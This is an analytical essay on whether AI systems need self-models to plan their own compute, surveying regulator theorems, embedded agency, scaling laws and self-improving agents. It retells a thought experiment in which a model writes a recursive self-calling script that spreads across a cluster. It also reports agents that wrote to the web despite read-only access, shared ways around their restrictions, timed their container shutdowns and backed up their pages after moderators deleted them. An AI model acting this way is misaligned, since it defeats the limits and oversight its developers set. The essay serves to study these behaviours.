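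### Does a good planner need a model at all?

A system that faces the same task at the same price every day does not even need a response curve. The rule "ask for four machines" would work perfectly. This is a problem for a well-known claim from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of it.

The claim goes back to Conant and Ashby (1970), who presented it as a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their set-up, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. For a thermostat, the state might be the temperature outside, the action turning on the heating, and the outcome the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning they vary as little as possible. They proved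 that the simplest regulator that achieves this always takes the same action in the same state.

The proof is short. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes vary less by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall. So a regulator that is as successful as possible can't mix actions with different outcomes. If it mixes actions with the same outcome, a simpler regulator could pick one and do just as well. Conant and Ashby conclude that the regulator's actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping", which they call a model, and that the living brain must also model its environment.

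Very little counts as a model in the good regulator theorem. As *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains, a regulator that takes the same action in every state satisfies the theorem, although it carries no information about the system. A planner that always asks for four machines is a regulator of this kind. The theorem's measure of success, low entropy in the outcome, is also odd, because a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F meets it. Conant and Ashby also assumed that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer the state from incomplete evidence. They acknowledged that regulators that are not models might be equally successful, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex.

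John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives conditions under which a regulator must build a model of the system it regulates. The regulator must make the best possible decisions while remembering as little as it can. It first receives some evidence about the system, and later information tells it which of many possible decisions it faces. These decisions are varied enough that any difference in its beliefs about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. Wentworth proved that such a regulator must remember exactly what a perfect reasoner would conclude about the system from the earlier evidence, and nothing else.

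In the machine example, a system is roughly in this position if it tests itself in the morning and learns the price of machines only in the afternoon. If the price could be almost anything, the system has to remember nearly its whole expected response curve, but it can forget how uncertain the estimate is, because the best choice depends only on the expected chances of success. If the price is always 5, it only has to remember the number four. It doesn't have to remember anything about its circuits in either case, unless some later decision depends on them.

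A more recent version of the theorem, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), explicitly includes systems that regulate themselves. The paper treats a model as something an observer attributes to a system. It proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses new information. These beliefs are always about the environment and may be trivial, so the theorem doesn't show that a system needs a model of itself to keep its own temperature steady.

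### General agents and world models

All these theorems concern a system with one job. A system that can pursue many different goals is less likely to manage with a fixed rule. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the most important result on this, proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment.

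The result assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what follows each action in a given state never change. The agent sees the current state completely and does not act at random. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate, a form of regret.

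Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues showed that one can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the goals get deeper and the failure rate falls. For an outcome with even odds and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. The error is also at most 0.07 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 1,001 steps.

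The proof works by offering the agent bets. The agent can take an action 100 times and aim for either at most r successes or more than r, and its first move shows which it has chosen. As r increases, an ideal agent will switch from aiming for more than r to aiming for at most r when r reaches the number of successes it should typically expect. The switching point reveals the probability the agent is acting on, without the agent having to state it. If it switches at about 35, the probability is about 0.35.

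Richens and colleagues also proved that the conclusion doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not by how much, and one can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. Likewise, in the machine example, a system making a single choice only needs to rank two, four and eight machines correctly.

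The method was tested on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The estimates were still good on average, and they improved with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Two papers weaken the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and its proof needs far fewer goals. The version for random agents requires a failure rate below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over the test goals, instead of on each one. In its bound, the average failure rate adds an error that deeper goals do not remove, so the model of an agent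 that often fails may stay imprecise.

### Does the theorem cover models of oneself?

In these proofs the agent is a rule for choosing actions and the environment is everything the actions affect, so the theorems imply nothing about whether an agent knows its own weights or circuits. But some of a system's own compute can belong to the environment, including the machines it can start, the quota on its account and whether a task ends up solved. If a system were good at a wide range of goals involving these, one could recover its response curve with the same bets. For example, if it had to choose between "at most r of 100 tasks solved with four machines" and "more than r", and its choice switched at about r = 50, it would be acting on a success rate of about 0.50. The proof would show that the system must have a response curve and some deployment-level knowledge, but not that it needs an account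 of how it works inside.

This extension is only an analogy, because some of the theorem's assumptions fail when a system plans its own compute. The agent in the theorem follows a fixed rule in a world with fixed probabilities. A system that gains more machines may think better and so choose differently, and a new version of the model may have a different response curve. Richens and colleagues also note that an agent with any failure rate above zero, or with goals of limited depth, need not learn very unlikely transitions. A system could therefore be good at everyday goals without knowing that its machines lose all their work once in ten thousand runs.

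Nayebi adds a reason to doubt that competence alone would force a system to know its mechanisms. When an agent can't observe the full state of the world, different hidden processes can produce identical observations in every test up to a given depth. Good performance then shows only that the agent's memory distinguishes situations that lead to different predictions. By the same reasoning, a system could succeed at every task about its own compute with a false account of its internal workings, provided that account predicts the same results as the true one. Nayebi's general point is that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes internal states its goals never test.

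But an agent whose goal does depend on mechanism would have to learn some of it. For example, a system that had to rewrite its own code for a different chip would need to distinguish chips. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats this as a normal part of building agents, where models describe the world at different levels of abstraction depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

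### Why a complete self-model is out of reach

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that a complete self-model is the ideal and a response curve merely a simpler substitute. It contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the entire game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the world she acts on and is made of the same parts as the rest of it. Because she is smaller than that world, she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

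This argument is about modelling the world, and it does not strictly rule out a complete description of oneself. A program can contain its own source code, as the programs in one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples do. But as Minsky saw, a machine can't use such a description to keep up with everything it does. An AI that knows its source code perfectly may also have imperfect knowledge of the hardware it runs on.

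Simulating every option completely would defeat the purpose of planning compute. To choose between one, two, four and eight machines this way, the system in the example would have to do the work of 15 machines. At 5 per machine, this would cost 75, five times the net gain from the best choice. The response curve is useful because it summarises runs that have already been done.

Complete self-knowledge can make a choice harder. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and reasons only by formal proof. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent found such a proof, it would take the $5, so the statement "I take the $10" would be false. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts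 as true, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" would be true. Finding the proof would therefore make its conclusion true, and Löb's theorem then implies that the proof exists. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5.

No language model chooses by searching for proofs in this way, so the example is mainly a warning about theory. An agent that can predict exactly what it will do has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that adding some uncertainty about the hardware solves the problem. They consider having the agent take each action occasionally, so that it learns the results from experience. For compute, this means sometimes running two machines or eight, which is also how one measures a response curve.

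Later work has made the theory more exact. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI, an ideal agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, as their model of an agent that stands outside its world. AIXI would need more computation than any real computer could do. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI fails in the ways its critics had described, focusing on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops agents with beliefs about whole universes, including how the agents themselves behave and learn. Their predictions become accurate over time if the true universe is among those they consider possible from the start, which is a demanding condition for an agent smaller than its universe. In this theory, an agent knows itself by predicting its own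 behaviour, and it can do this without knowing how its parts are arranged.

### What developers learn from the weights and from the curve

Nobody knows a general way to read from a language model's weights how many hard mathematics problems it will solve. Even the model's developers can't do this, though they come closer than anyone to having complete mechanistic knowledge of it. They have every weight, the code that applies them and the specifications of the chips, which in principle determine the probability of everything the model could write. Zhou and colleagues could download every weight of the model they studied, but they still had to run it on test problems to measure its response curve.

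Even a system that could read its own weight file would have to test itself, or find someone else's tests, to learn what it could do. This may change if researchers learn to predict abilities from a network's internal activity. They can already link some narrow behaviours to particular patterns of that activity, such as those that mark a message as the model's own, but a response curve depends on far more of the network.

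When developers plan how much compute to spend on training, they rely on a curve. During training, a model tries to predict the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it does. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls as a power of the compute used for training:

L = a × C^(−b)

In the formula L = aC^(−b), L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Kaplan and colleagues found b to be about 0.05. Doubling the compute therefore reduces the loss by about 3.4%, since 2^(−0.05) is about 0.966. Ten times the compute reduces it by 11%, and halving the loss would take twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute. Developers can fit the formula to the results of several small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it, using constants that don't describe any circuit in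 the model.

Researchers have since corrected and extended these laws, often adding a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that developers should increase model size and training text at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat the 280-billion-weight Gopher, though both took about the same compute to train. Measuring more curves was enough to correct the error. Developers now also need response curves for the compute a finished model uses when it reasons at length, which the training laws do not cover.

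The curve also doesn't show which particular abilities a system will gain. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. A system that knew only its training curve could estimate how much better it would predict text after ten times as much training, but not whether it could then do the task it wanted the compute for.

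## Which plans about compute need only a coarse self-model?

The system in the last section already knew that it could ask for one, two or four machines, and only had to choose. Outside such an example, a system also has to think of the option and find a way to take it. It might plan to run longer to do more work on a task, keep its process alive when something is about to stop it, or put more copies of itself to work.

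| Plan | What the system must believe to think of it | What it must find out to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Run longer | More time would improve this answer. | The time limit, and whether anyone can extend it |
| Keep running | Something will stop this process before the task is done. | What stops it, and when |
| Use more copies | A model like this one could do part of the work. | A command that starts a run, and an account that allows it |

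The middle column lists coarse beliefs that most people who have read about language models hold. The facts in the right-hand column are about one particular deployment, so a system can't learn them from general reading.

### The paperclip script

The online essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is a thought experiment about a developer who has built a text predictor and believes its weaknesses make it safe. The model has no goals beyond answering the question. It has no memory, and a single pass through the network gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. Its training text never mentioned the model itself or the machine it runs on. It doesn't know what day it is, where it is or whom it works for. Each session opens with one line describing a conversation with a language model that is smart, helpful, concise and truthful.

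The developer needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model suggests two online shops. The developer asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short shell script, a list of commands for a computer to run in order. The script does the following:

1. It gives a short name to the command `./query-model`, which is supposed to put a question to the model.
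2. It stores an introduction to go in front of every question. This explains that the text is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that the model can be queried recursively, so an answer may itself contain further calls to the model.
3. It asks the model for a list of ideas.
4. For each idea, it asks a fresh run of the model for code that implements the idea.
5. It runs that code immediately, without anyone checking it.

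The script would start eleven runs for ten ideas, and any program those runs write could start more. The developer had asked about paperclips, but the answer was a plan to use more compute.

The model had very little information about itself when it wrote this. Only the opening line indicated that it was a language model, and according to the essay, one could say it only knew to play the part of one. Otherwise it relied on general knowledge that language models can list ideas and write simple programs, and that a script can call them.

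This general knowledge includes a rough response curve, but the plan hardly depends on its accuracy. If each idea independently had a 5% chance of working, at least one of ten would work 40% of the time. If the chance were 2%, that figure would be 18%. When runs take little compute, the script is worth trying in either case.

The model had no information about how people run it, so it made up the command `./query-model`. Nothing in the story suggests that this file exists, though the name is plausible. If it doesn't exist, the first question causes an error, the list of ideas comes back empty, and the script ends without doing anything.

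The developer had started the session by typing a command that named both the program and the model, but the model received only the text inside the session. If the developer had pasted the command into the question, the model could have written a working call, perhaps after a small change to suit a script. Category-level knowledge and common knowledge about what language models can do were therefore enough to form the plan, but the model needed one deployment-level fact to carry it out.

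Knowing that fact would not have guaranteed success, because the printed script also contains a spelling mistake, which may be the author's own. The script stores each idea under the name `SUGGESTION` but looks it up under `SUGESTION`. A shell normally treats an unknown name as empty text, so each later run would be asked to implement nothing. An ordinary programming error can make a plan about compute fail just as a lack of self-knowledge can.

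The script doesn't require self-location either. It uses "the model" as it might use a calculator, so the plan works equally well if the model never connects `./query-model` with itself. Kokotajlo's OracleBot, which has no concept of itself, could have written the script. The author makes a similar point by imagining that the developer forbids the model to call itself. In this scenario, the model replies that the most effective way to get paperclips is to find another model and ask it to write the script.

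### If the developer had run it

In the story, the developer reads the script, decides not to run it and buys the paperclips from a shop. The author thinks that if the developer had run it, the code might have crashed, since programs are fragile and the model had to guess at many details. It might also have placed a large number of orders, or tried to and failed to log in.

In the worst case, one run notices that the programs around it are poorly coordinated and suggests measuring the time left and passing the figure on to later runs. The next run can't change the program that is already running, so it writes a new version that does this. Later runs inspect the computer they are on and put what they find into the prompts of further runs. They spread to the other machines in the developer's cluster using a command in the shell history that shows how to reach them. One branch begins to store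 its results in a database, finds that it is better organised than the others, and shuts them down after saving their programs, all without the underlying model becoming any smarter.

At each step, the runs need another fact about their deployment, which they get by measuring the time left, reading the shell's history to find the other machines, or checking stored results to see how the branches are doing. No run examines the model's weights. The self-model is stored in prompts and files, so it can become quite detailed even though each run begins with almost no knowledge of itself.

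The chain of events is long, however. If it had ten steps and each worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work only 11% of the time. The author answers that only one branch has to survive, and with twenty independent branches at 11% each, the chance that at least one survives would be 90%. But the branches are not independent, because they all come from one model and tend to share its mistakes. For example, a wrong command at the top of the script would stop all of them from starting.

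### Objections to the story

Some commenters objected to the story. One thought the developer had already acted badly by relying on the model's deficiencies for safety, because a much larger version would foreseeably be dangerous. The author replied that the model was a test case, intended to make people state exactly which of its limits would fail, and was never meant to be safe. The author also said that this model differed from a dangerous one in more than size, since most of the listed limits were differences in kind.

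In the same comment, this reader wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, seems to treat optimality and agency as the same thing. On that view, the story is about a partly coherent planner that stumbles on a way to build a fully coherent one, which need not share its goals. The author doubted that Yudkowsky holds this view, and also doubted that it is right, because a line fitted to the points on a chart may be the best possible fit but doesn't search for anything. The disagreement affects whether we should call the original model a planner, but either way the model had one line of text about itself.

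The author and a commenter also discussed whether highly optimised answers are dangerous in themselves. The commenter gave the example of a measurement accurate to the width of an atom. The ability to make it might be dangerous, but the result is only a number on paper. The author accepted the example and explained that the task is narrow, which leaves little room for surprising answers. The same explanation fits the script. "Get lots of paperclips" allows almost any means, including more runs of a model, whereas a request to convert inches to centimetres does not.

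The harshest critic complained that the essay presents an intuition as an argument, and that its claims about agency and optimisation are false on any reasonable definition of the terms. This is a fair criticism of the ending, which depends on a series of invented events that can't establish what a real model would do. But the point about self-knowledge doesn't depend on the ending, because anyone can read the script and count how many facts about the model it uses.

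A reader also recalled a real demonstration that resembles the first part of the story. Someone had ChatGPT act out a computer terminal connected to an imaginary internet, then visited the address where ChatGPT would be. ChatGPT inferred that a language model like itself should be there and answered as one. It was right about what kind of thing it was, but the computer, the network and the assistant at that address were fictional, just as the model in the script is right about its category but invents the command.

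### Agents that timed their own runs

The model in the story can only print text, but many current AI systems are agents, which run commands themselves and see the results, so they can check their guesses about their deployment. In 2026 investigators found agents doing this to learn when their runs would end.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published in September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. The investigators' best guess is that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task of looking up information on the web, though they don't know whether this was for training or testing. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write with their reading access, and used an old German-language wiki to ask for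 answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents manage their running time, cites this investigation as a case of agents using an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end. A secondary account, noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, quotes the messages. An agent calling itself OpenAIResearchApr23 wrote a program that contacted an outside counting service about every one and a half seconds and numbered each contact. The program ran in the agent's container, the closed-off environment where its commands run, so the contacts would stop when the container shut down, and the last number would show when that happened. The agent wrote that this should mark the shutdown relative to "R6", apparently the sixth round of questions.

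An outside service was necessary because a process can't record its own end. It can only leave evidence for someone else to read later. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that even during a run, a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context. But agents in the same setup probably face the same limits, so evidence from one run can guide the next.

The method can be precise, but its results are easy to misread. If the first contact is numbered 0 and the last is numbered 400, the container closed between 600 and 601.5 seconds after the program started. But if the agent started the program 20 seconds late, the container lasted 20 seconds longer than the count suggests. The agent made this kind of mistake. According to noze, it later published a correction, explaining that its first attempt had started late and that the terminal's clock ran at a different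 speed from that of the scaffold, the software around a model that passes it tasks and collects its answers.

An error in an agent's clock can matter more than a large error about its own abilities. Suppose an agent has 13 seconds to answer a question. Its chance of being right is 60% after 11 seconds and rises by one percentage point each second after that, but a late answer earns no credit. Its clock runs 10% slow, so it shows 9 seconds when 10 have passed.

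| The agent aims to answer at (its own clock) | Actual time | Chance of a correct answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 61% |
| 12.5 seconds | 13.9 seconds | 0% |

The agent would lose very little by misjudging how much each second helps. If it thought each second added three points, for example, it would still want to answer shortly before the deadline. But it would lose everything if it trusted the slow clock and aimed for the last half second. It therefore needs only a rough response curve, but it must know the deadline and the clock speed to within about a second or else leave a safety margin.

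Another agent worked out what happened at the end of a run. In a message that noze quotes, it warned the others that the fifth round was probably the last and that a session ended once the agent had answered. It advised them to start posting to the wiki in the background, so that the post would not delay them, and then to answer within 13 seconds. To give this advice, the agent had to know the order of events in its deployment but nothing about how it thinks. It also accepted that the run would end and planned around that.

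### Finishing the task or gaining compute?

The most innocent reading is that the agents wanted to finish a timed task. An agent can check how much time is left without planning to extend its session, since it may lose an answer it has already found if it doesn't know when the session closes. collusion.wiki supports this reading, concluding that the agents communicated primarily to succeed at their task. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) similarly describes a message board for trading answers on a timed test.

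On this reading, the agents had ordinary aims but not ordinary methods. The developers had blocked writing to the internet, and the agents cooperated to gain an advantage that the developers had not intended. An agent can break rules simply because it wants to finish a task.

The heartbeat fits this explanation slightly less well than the other messages. An agent needs to know the deadline for each question, but it doesn't obviously need to know how long its container will last compared with the sixth round. If the container outlasted the questions, the agent could use the remaining time for more lookups, for posting or for something unrelated. We can't tell from the quoted messages which of these it had in mind. In them, agents measure when the run will end and advise others how to prepare, but none proposes a way to delay it. The messages are good evidence that agents sought deployment-level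 facts about their own runs, but weak evidence that they planned to keep running.

The message board is a clearer case of a plan that used more compute. Once an agent posted an answer, others could use it without repeating the lookup, so an agent that read the wiki benefited from computing done by many other runs. The paperclip script was meant to get the same benefit through `./query-model`, but the agents using the wiki didn't have to start any copies, because the other runs already existed. They only had to believe that others had similar questions and know that the wiki would accept their posts.

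It is less clear that this compute was the agents' *own*, since Hao and Ho found that a model's training can affect whether it counts a copy as "me". But the agents didn't need to settle this, since an answer from an unrelated source would have been just as useful. A planner can benefit from other copies without including them in its self-model.

The closest the agents came to a plan for surviving a shutdown was trying to preserve their notes, not a running process. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* reports that the agents created backup pages when a moderator began deleting their pages in June. The researchers also found messages about how to maintain communication after agents had been shut down. For a system whose next run starts without any memory, notes may be the only part of its work that can last. An agent can plan for its notes to survive if it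 knows that runs end, that other runs will follow and that a certain page will still be there. Preserving a running process would be harder, because the agent would have to find out what stops the process and get around that.

Eastern Eye reports that about half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and that much of the traffic came through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI uses. This is limited evidence about the agents, because names are easy to invent and many companies use Azure. OpenAI said it couldn't respond meaningfully to the findings because it had not received the report before publication. It did say that the episode was unconnected to the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and it rejected claims that its lawyers had discouraged employees from investigating.

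The investigators could also read only what the agents posted. They acknowledge that the agents' chains of thought, which OpenAI holds, would give much more evidence about motives. Even direct evidence about timing is easy to over-interpret. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko warn that stopping early, or sleeping until time is up, does not show that an agent is evading its monitors.

Records of what the agents did after reading the counter would help separate the two explanations. An agent that only wanted to finish its task would use the reading to answer earlier or post its findings before the session closed, while one that wanted more compute would look for whatever set the limit and try to change it.

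## Which plans need technical detail, and where does the detail come from?

The agents on the message board made better use of runs that someone else had set up. A system could also try to get more work out of each chip, rewrite its surrounding software, or change its own weights. These plans do need technical facts, and deeper changes generally need more of them. In the documented cases, the AI systems got these facts from source code, documents and tests.

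### Making the computation faster

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Two versions of Gemini 2.0 propose edits. The system runs each edited program, records its score and includes some of the earlier programs in the prompts for the next round.

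One of the programs they improved helps train Gemini models. Training involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, and engineers have to divide each multiplication into smaller tiles so the chip doesn't waste time moving data. The best tile size depends on the chip's memory, the shapes its multiplication unit handles best, what else needs memory at that moment, and details of the compiler, which translates code into the chip's instructions. Engineers could spend months working out a good rule for choosing the size.

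The language models wrote candidate rules, and AlphaEvolve timed them on real chips. The team used half of the table shapes for the search and tested whether the best rule also worked on the other half. The winning rule made this part of the program 23% faster than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that this part took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. To speed itself up, a system therefore has to know where its time goes, which it can find out by timing each part.

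Another of AlphaEvolve's rules needed much less detail. It helps to decide which machine in Google's data centres should take an incoming job, and it uses only the job's needs and the machine's free capacity:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. A job that would use half of both on one machine scores −3 there. If it would use half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory on another, it scores −5.8, because it would leave that machine with a lot of memory and too few processors to use it. The engineers scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The rule contains no facts about AI, but once Google adopted it, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity that would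 otherwise have stood idle, freeing up machines for AI.

Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% for one version of attention, a calculation that language models perform in every pass. It presents the work as helping to train the models behind AlphaEvolve. The work did help train the same model family, but the search did not depend on that connection. The models received code and scores, and an abbreviated sample prompt from Novikov and colleagues contains an instruction to act as an expert software developer but no description of the model. The same search would have worked on a competitor's training code. The benefit went to later models, since the models that wrote the rule had already finished training.

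Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar task, which the company gives to each new model. Claude, its language model, receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

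Anthropic took these measurements on its own models. The company warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't imply that real training would become 52 times faster. Experts had already tuned the Gemini code, which helps explain why AlphaEvolve gained only 23%. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative because they had the same task. The comparison shows rapid improvement in finding faster code, but not in self-knowledge, since the code trains a small model that isn't Claude.

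The models in both cases also drew on what they had read. They learned to program from text, and AlphaEvolve's users can add equations, code or scientific papers to the prompt. When the documents don't contain the answer, a system can run tests. In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. The search took about two hours, and the company estimates that it would normally take two to three days of work.

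### Rewriting the software around a model

The scaffold around an agent's language model is ordinary code, so an agent that can edit code can edit its own scaffold if it has the files and permission to change them.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change would help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one until capable language-model agents appeared, and the Darwin Gödel Machine then replaced the proofs with tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) defines self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent modifies its own code. In each round, the system picks parent agents from an archive, has them write modified versions of themselves, and tests the results. It discards new agents that no longer work as coding agents. It keeps many of the others, not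 just the best, because a mediocre agent may have a better descendant.

The language model inside the agents stays frozen, and only the scaffold changes. SWE-bench gives an agent a real codebase with a bug report and checks the fix with the project's own tests. The best agent's score on it rose from 20% to 50%. The improved scaffold also raised the scores of other language models, so the edits can't have depended entirely on peculiarities of the original model's circuits.

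To make these edits, an agent needs the scaffold's source code and a way to run tests, and the researchers provided both. It can read the code as it would read anyone else's, and a different agent could make the same edits. But because the agent runs on the scaffold it edits, a better scaffold can make its next edit better, whether or not it knows that the code is its own.

Related systems differ in what they let an agent edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. According to *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), HyperAgents can edit more, including the procedure that makes the modifications. That paper's own system keeps the coding agent fixed and improves only its written guidance and skills. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

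The same survey covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, because an agent that scores well on tests isn't necessarily good at producing better agents. Developers can therefore estimate even an agent's capacity for future improvement from test results, without examining how the agent works inside.

### Changing the model itself

A system could change its own model by training it further or by editing particular parts. Training requires the weights, some examples or tasks, a way to score performance, and enough compute. It doesn't require knowing what any of the weights does, so developers can build models whose workings they can't explain.

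Agents can already do some research on training in this way. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they recovered between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the weak supervisor got 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%, the strong model would get about 65% right with the humans' methods and 79% with the agents'.

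The agents proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and shared findings with one another. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents trained other models, not themselves. Even so, their method shows that a system can look for better ways to train a model by comparing scores, without a theory of the model's circuits.

Editing particular parts of a model is harder. The researchers who overwrote the activity that marks a message as the model's own had to find that activity first. A language model can't find it just by reading its own weight file. Even at one token per weight, a model with 32 billion weights would fill a million-token context (the text it can take in at once) 32,000 times. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, add that there is no established evidence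 that deployed language models can access or control their own weights.

Knowledge of particular parts would still be useful for some compute plans. For example, a system that wanted to reduce its hardware needs by removing some of its parts would have to know which ones it could do without. In one experiment, a small network learned something close to this about itself.

### A network that experiments on itself

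In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built small networks of 24 parts, each with a role hidden from the system learning about them. Three parts were critical. Others formed redundant pairs, in which either part could do the job alone, or synergistic pairs, which worked only while both parts were active. Some parts had a standby that could replace them, and the rest did little or nothing.

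The system learned about a network by switching off parts of it and measuring how much its output changed. Let C(i) be the change when part i is off, and C(i, j) the change when both i and j are off. The interaction between them is

J = C(i, j) − C(i) − C(j)

For a redundant pair, switching off either part alone might change the output by 0.01, but switching off both might change it by 0.20, so J is 0.18. For a synergistic pair, switching off either part stops the pair from working. If this changes the output by 0.05, switching off both also changes it by 0.05, so J is −0.05. When J is zero, the effect of switching off both parts is the sum of their separate effects.

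The system tested every part separately, along with 56 of the 276 possible pairs. It then used the results to predict the effects of pairs it hadn't tried. As the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, its average prediction error fell from 0.034 to 0.015. When Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs, the error was about five times as large, which shows that the system was using what it had learned about particular pairs.

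The system was much better at finding redundancy than synergy. On a scale where 1 means ranking every true pair of a kind above all other pairs, it scored 0.54 for redundancy and 0.02 for synergy. Adding up separate effects scored 0.01 for both. The system predicted the correct sign of J for 58 of 60 redundant pairs but only 18% of synergistic ones. The experiment doesn't show why, but the cause could be the choice of tests, how the system represented the parts, or how it made predictions.

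Tomaszewski then had the system choose which one of six pairs to switch off so that the output would change as little as possible. The table shows the regret of its choices, from 0 for the best available choice to 1 for the worst.

| Kind of decision | Using the learned self-model | Adding up separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs matter | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.21 | 0.01 |
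| Synergistic pairs matter | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All decisions | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The self-model did better than choosing at random, which gave a regret of 0.38, but its overall advantage over adding up separate effects was too small to be statistically reliable. The more detailed self-model helped when the decision involved redundancy and hurt otherwise. For many plans, a record of what happened when each part was off would have been enough.

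The results were also mixed on ordinary image-recognition networks, where the system chose which parts to back up so that the network would cope better with damage. On pictures of clothing, choosing with the learned predictions gave about 0.5 percentage points higher accuracy after damage than directly testing the same number of repairs and choosing the best. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the difference across 82 networks was 0.03 points, effectively zero.

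It's a little generous to say that these networks learned about themselves, because in the 24-part experiments that measured learning and choices, a separate statistical program made the predictions from tests that the experiment allowed it to run. Outside researchers with the same access could have learned the same things. The method would also be hard to scale up, because a network with a million parts has about 500 billion pairs of parts. A rule designed to pick the most informative tests did no better than choosing at random.

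### The argument for an introspection threshold

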